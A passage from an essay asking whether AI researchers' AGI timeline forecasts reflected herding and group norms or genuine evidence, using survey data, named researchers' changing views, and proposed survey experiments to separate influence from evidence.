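|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 | 2.5 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 104 | 169 | 1.6 |
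| AI researcher | 109 | 124 | 1.1 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 | 1.3 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |

The figures for HLMI and truck drivers fit this prediction, but those for shop work and AI research don't. No taboo would have stopped North Americans from saying that machines would soon replace shop assistants, yet they expected this to take twice as long as the other group did. The two groups nearly agreed on when AI research would be automated, although that is about as close to AGI as automating a single job can be. The FAOL sample was small, so some of the differences in the lower rows may be due to chance.

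North Americans were sometimes the less sceptical group. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe.

### What Hinton and Bengio remembered

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio's forecast had shortened in much the same way.

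These two had less to fear from their colleagues' opinions than almost anyone in AI. If even they thought AGI was far off, fear of looking foolish is unlikely to be the main reason others did. Their views could still have influenced everyone else's. In the cascade model, someone whose hint is known to be even slightly better than other people's can start a cascade on her own, because the next person will defer to her. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the high court of ancient Israel voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the influence of the most senior judges.

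However, people's memories of their old forecasts are weak evidence, especially when they are explaining why they changed their minds. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes Hinton as refusing to say anything about AI more than five years ahead, because he didn't think anyone could see much further. He may have privately thought 30 to 50 years and kept quiet about it, or he may equally have had no date in mind until he looked back in 2023. Even if he did keep quiet, modesty about his ability to predict would explain his silence as well as fear for his reputation would.

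The same review quotes Ng as saying that AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or thousands. It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who used to publish an AGI forecast at the end of each year. His last one gave a mean date of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. Legg published these forecasts when talk of near-term AGI was supposedly unacceptable, and he went on to help run one of the most admired laboratories in the field. The norm therefore did not silence everyone, though a company founder may have needed his colleagues' approval less than a young academic did.

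### The record of failed predictions

A researcher in 2016 could have thought AGI was far off simply because earlier predictions had gone so badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made before 2015. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from non-experts'. Many people had predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that experts tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives.

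When people have been saying "about twenty years" for decades, it is reasonable to be somewhat suspicious of the next person who says it, and to forecast 45 years instead. The 2023 and 2024 respondents forecast HLMI in 24 and 18 years respectively, which returned to the range that had so often been wrong. They had much better evidence than the earlier forecasters, who presumably also thought their evidence was good.

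Many researchers still expected setbacks after 2016. In the 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues found that 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 62% within thirty. Bowman thought experience could justify such caution. He wrote that it is rational to be extremely sceptical of encouraging new results when high scores on well-known tests usually lead to disappointment.

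Personal memories of the AI winters can't have been the main cause, though. The typical respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, and those who had been in it longest did not give noticeably later dates. Most respondents must have learned about the winters from teachers, colleagues or books. This explanation therefore overlaps with the one from group norms, because a warning that older researchers pass on to younger ones is a norm as well as a summary of evidence.

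The survey results also fit this explanation poorly. The 2016 respondents gave a later date than Müller and Bostrom's experts had a few years earlier, even though neural networks had made striking progress in between. If past failures were leading researchers to give late dates, that progress should have led them to give earlier ones. However, the difference may mainly reflect whom each survey asked.

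### A question outside daily work

Most machine learning researchers don't need to know when AGI will arrive. Someone who works on image recognition can have a successful career without ever considering the question, and few respondents to the 2023 survey had thought about it a great deal.

Inattention explains several things that a norm in favour of late dates does not. If researchers had thought little about the question, their answers would vary widely and depend heavily on its wording, as they did. Inattention also explains how forecasts could change quickly in 2023 without anyone abandoning a firm position, because ChatGPT may have led many researchers to think about the question properly for the first time.

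Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the doubts about scaling in 2022, because many NLP researchers worked with language models every day and most still rejected the strong claim for scaling. But someone can know a great deal about language models without ever having considered how long it will be before machines can do every job.

Colleagues could still have influenced researchers who gave the question little thought, since a researcher who has never worked out a date will probably give one that sounds normal among the people around her.

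Past failures or inattention could explain the delay in the forecasts even if researchers said what they thought. Forecasters with no reputation in machine learning to protect also underestimated AI, often by more than the researchers did, and an average forecast can lag behind the evidence even when forecasters don't copy each other. Group norms may have added to the delay, but no one has yet found an error in the forecasts that only norms can explain.

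### Could the shorter forecasts be herding too?

The same suspicion applies to people who expect AGI soon. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that respondents to the surveys Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence* were probably influenced by Singularitarian thinking, the belief that superintelligence will soon transform the world. People who agree to forecast AGI also tend to be those who already think it matters, a problem Müller and Bostrom acknowledged. If this is right, some of the later movement from 2040 to 2061 came from asking a less enthusiastic group. Like Yudkowsky's argument, this one identifies a plausible influence but doesn't measure how far it moved anyone's forecast.

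The researchers who answered in October 2023 had also heard Hinton and Bengio change their minds in public. In the cascade model, respected people who reverse their position can lead everyone else to do the same. But both men were warning mainly about danger. If respondents had been following them, their risk estimates should have risen as their timelines shortened, but the median risk estimates stayed the same. Respondents seem to have reacted to what the new systems could do without adopting Hinton's and Bengio's fears. They might have followed the two men on timing alone, but that would be oddly selective.

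Judging by how little they disagree, people who work on AI safety seem more prone to herding than machine learning researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety forecast when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. The median answer was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045, 19 years away. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by comparison, about 15% of the respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it at least 50 years away.

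This comparison is a little unfair, because automating 90% of jobs is easier than automating every task, and three years of progress had made very late dates less plausible. Selection could also produce the narrow range without any copying. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 is less likely to make a career of AI safety, and less likely still to become one of its leaders. People who have studied a question for years may also agree because they have read the same evidence. But similar allowances apply to the machine learning researchers of 2016, who agreed much less.

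A sharper test came in November 2026, when Mother Jones reported that several influential people in AI safety had become far more alarmed within a few weeks. Kokotajlo wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". Cotra, now at METR, said that some evidence taken at face value implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones noted that even most people who fear such disasters thought they were more likely to be years away than months.

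The most influential new evidence was a report METR had published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, very roughly, AI development there was going twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying it could help competitors.

These are close to the conditions in which cascades form. Four people saw the evidence, while nearly everyone else saw only what those four had concluded and how alarmed other people had become. The group is also small and close-knit. Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Someone who hears three respected people express alarm may count that as three pieces of evidence when all three are relying on the same one.

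None of this shows that the alarm was mistaken or that it was a cascade. The report was public evidence, so people who trust METR had a good reason to react at the same time. They also didn't all defer to it. Cotra called for far more and better evidence, and one sceptic of intelligence explosions complained that the report left out too much. Kokotajlo's "after all" also suggests that he had come to expect the explosion later than 2027, which fits his finding that progress in 2025 was slower than in his scenario. He would not have moved to a later date if the group had only encouraged earlier ones.

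Soon afterwards OpenAI published richer data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's, it found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. If the alarm came from a cascade, this kind of news should reverse much of it, whereas people with stronger reasons of their own should change their minds less. But OpenAI's data describe a different company, so someone could reasonably accept both results.

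### How to tell influence from evidence

Bikhchandani and Sharma call it "spurious herding" when people act alike only because they have seen the same news. They warn that in financial markets it may be impossible to tell this from real imitation, partly because economists see what investors buy but rarely what they expect. Surveys of AI researchers do record what people expect, but not what each person had seen, whom they had listened to, or when they changed their mind.

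AI Impacts already varies the wording of its questions at random, and it could also tell a random half of respondents what the previous survey found before asking for their forecasts. If people who were told nothing gave an average of 20 years, and people who were told that their colleagues had said 45 years gave an average of 30, the second group would have given their colleagues' view a weight of 40% (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 45 = 30). This would measure how much researchers influence one another, but not whether they are wrong to take their colleagues' views into account.

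AI Impacts could test whether reputation affects forecasts by telling a random half of those who agree to take part that it will publish their names next to their forecasts. If fear of embarrassment makes people give later dates, the named group's dates should be later than the anonymous group's. Today, that fear might instead make people give earlier dates. AI Impacts could also ask respondents to predict their colleagues' answers, as Michael et al. did, which would show whether researchers misjudge one another's views on AGI dates as badly as they did on scaling.

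Tracking when forecasts change would help to separate the remaining explanations. If the same few hundred people gave a forecast every month, researchers could compare how much the dates moved after a new model came out with how much they moved after a famous colleague issued a warning. Movement only after the warnings would suggest that people were deferring to colleagues, while movement when they first tried the model, before anyone prominent had commented, would suggest that they were responding to evidence.

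These experiments would work only for future forecasts. Nobody can repeat the 2016 survey with names attached, and asking people today what they thought then would mostly test their memories. The best remaining evidence is what researchers wrote privately at the time, in emails, grant applications and reviews of one another's papers. If many of them gave earlier dates there than in public, that would support the claim about norms much more strongly than anything in the surveys does.
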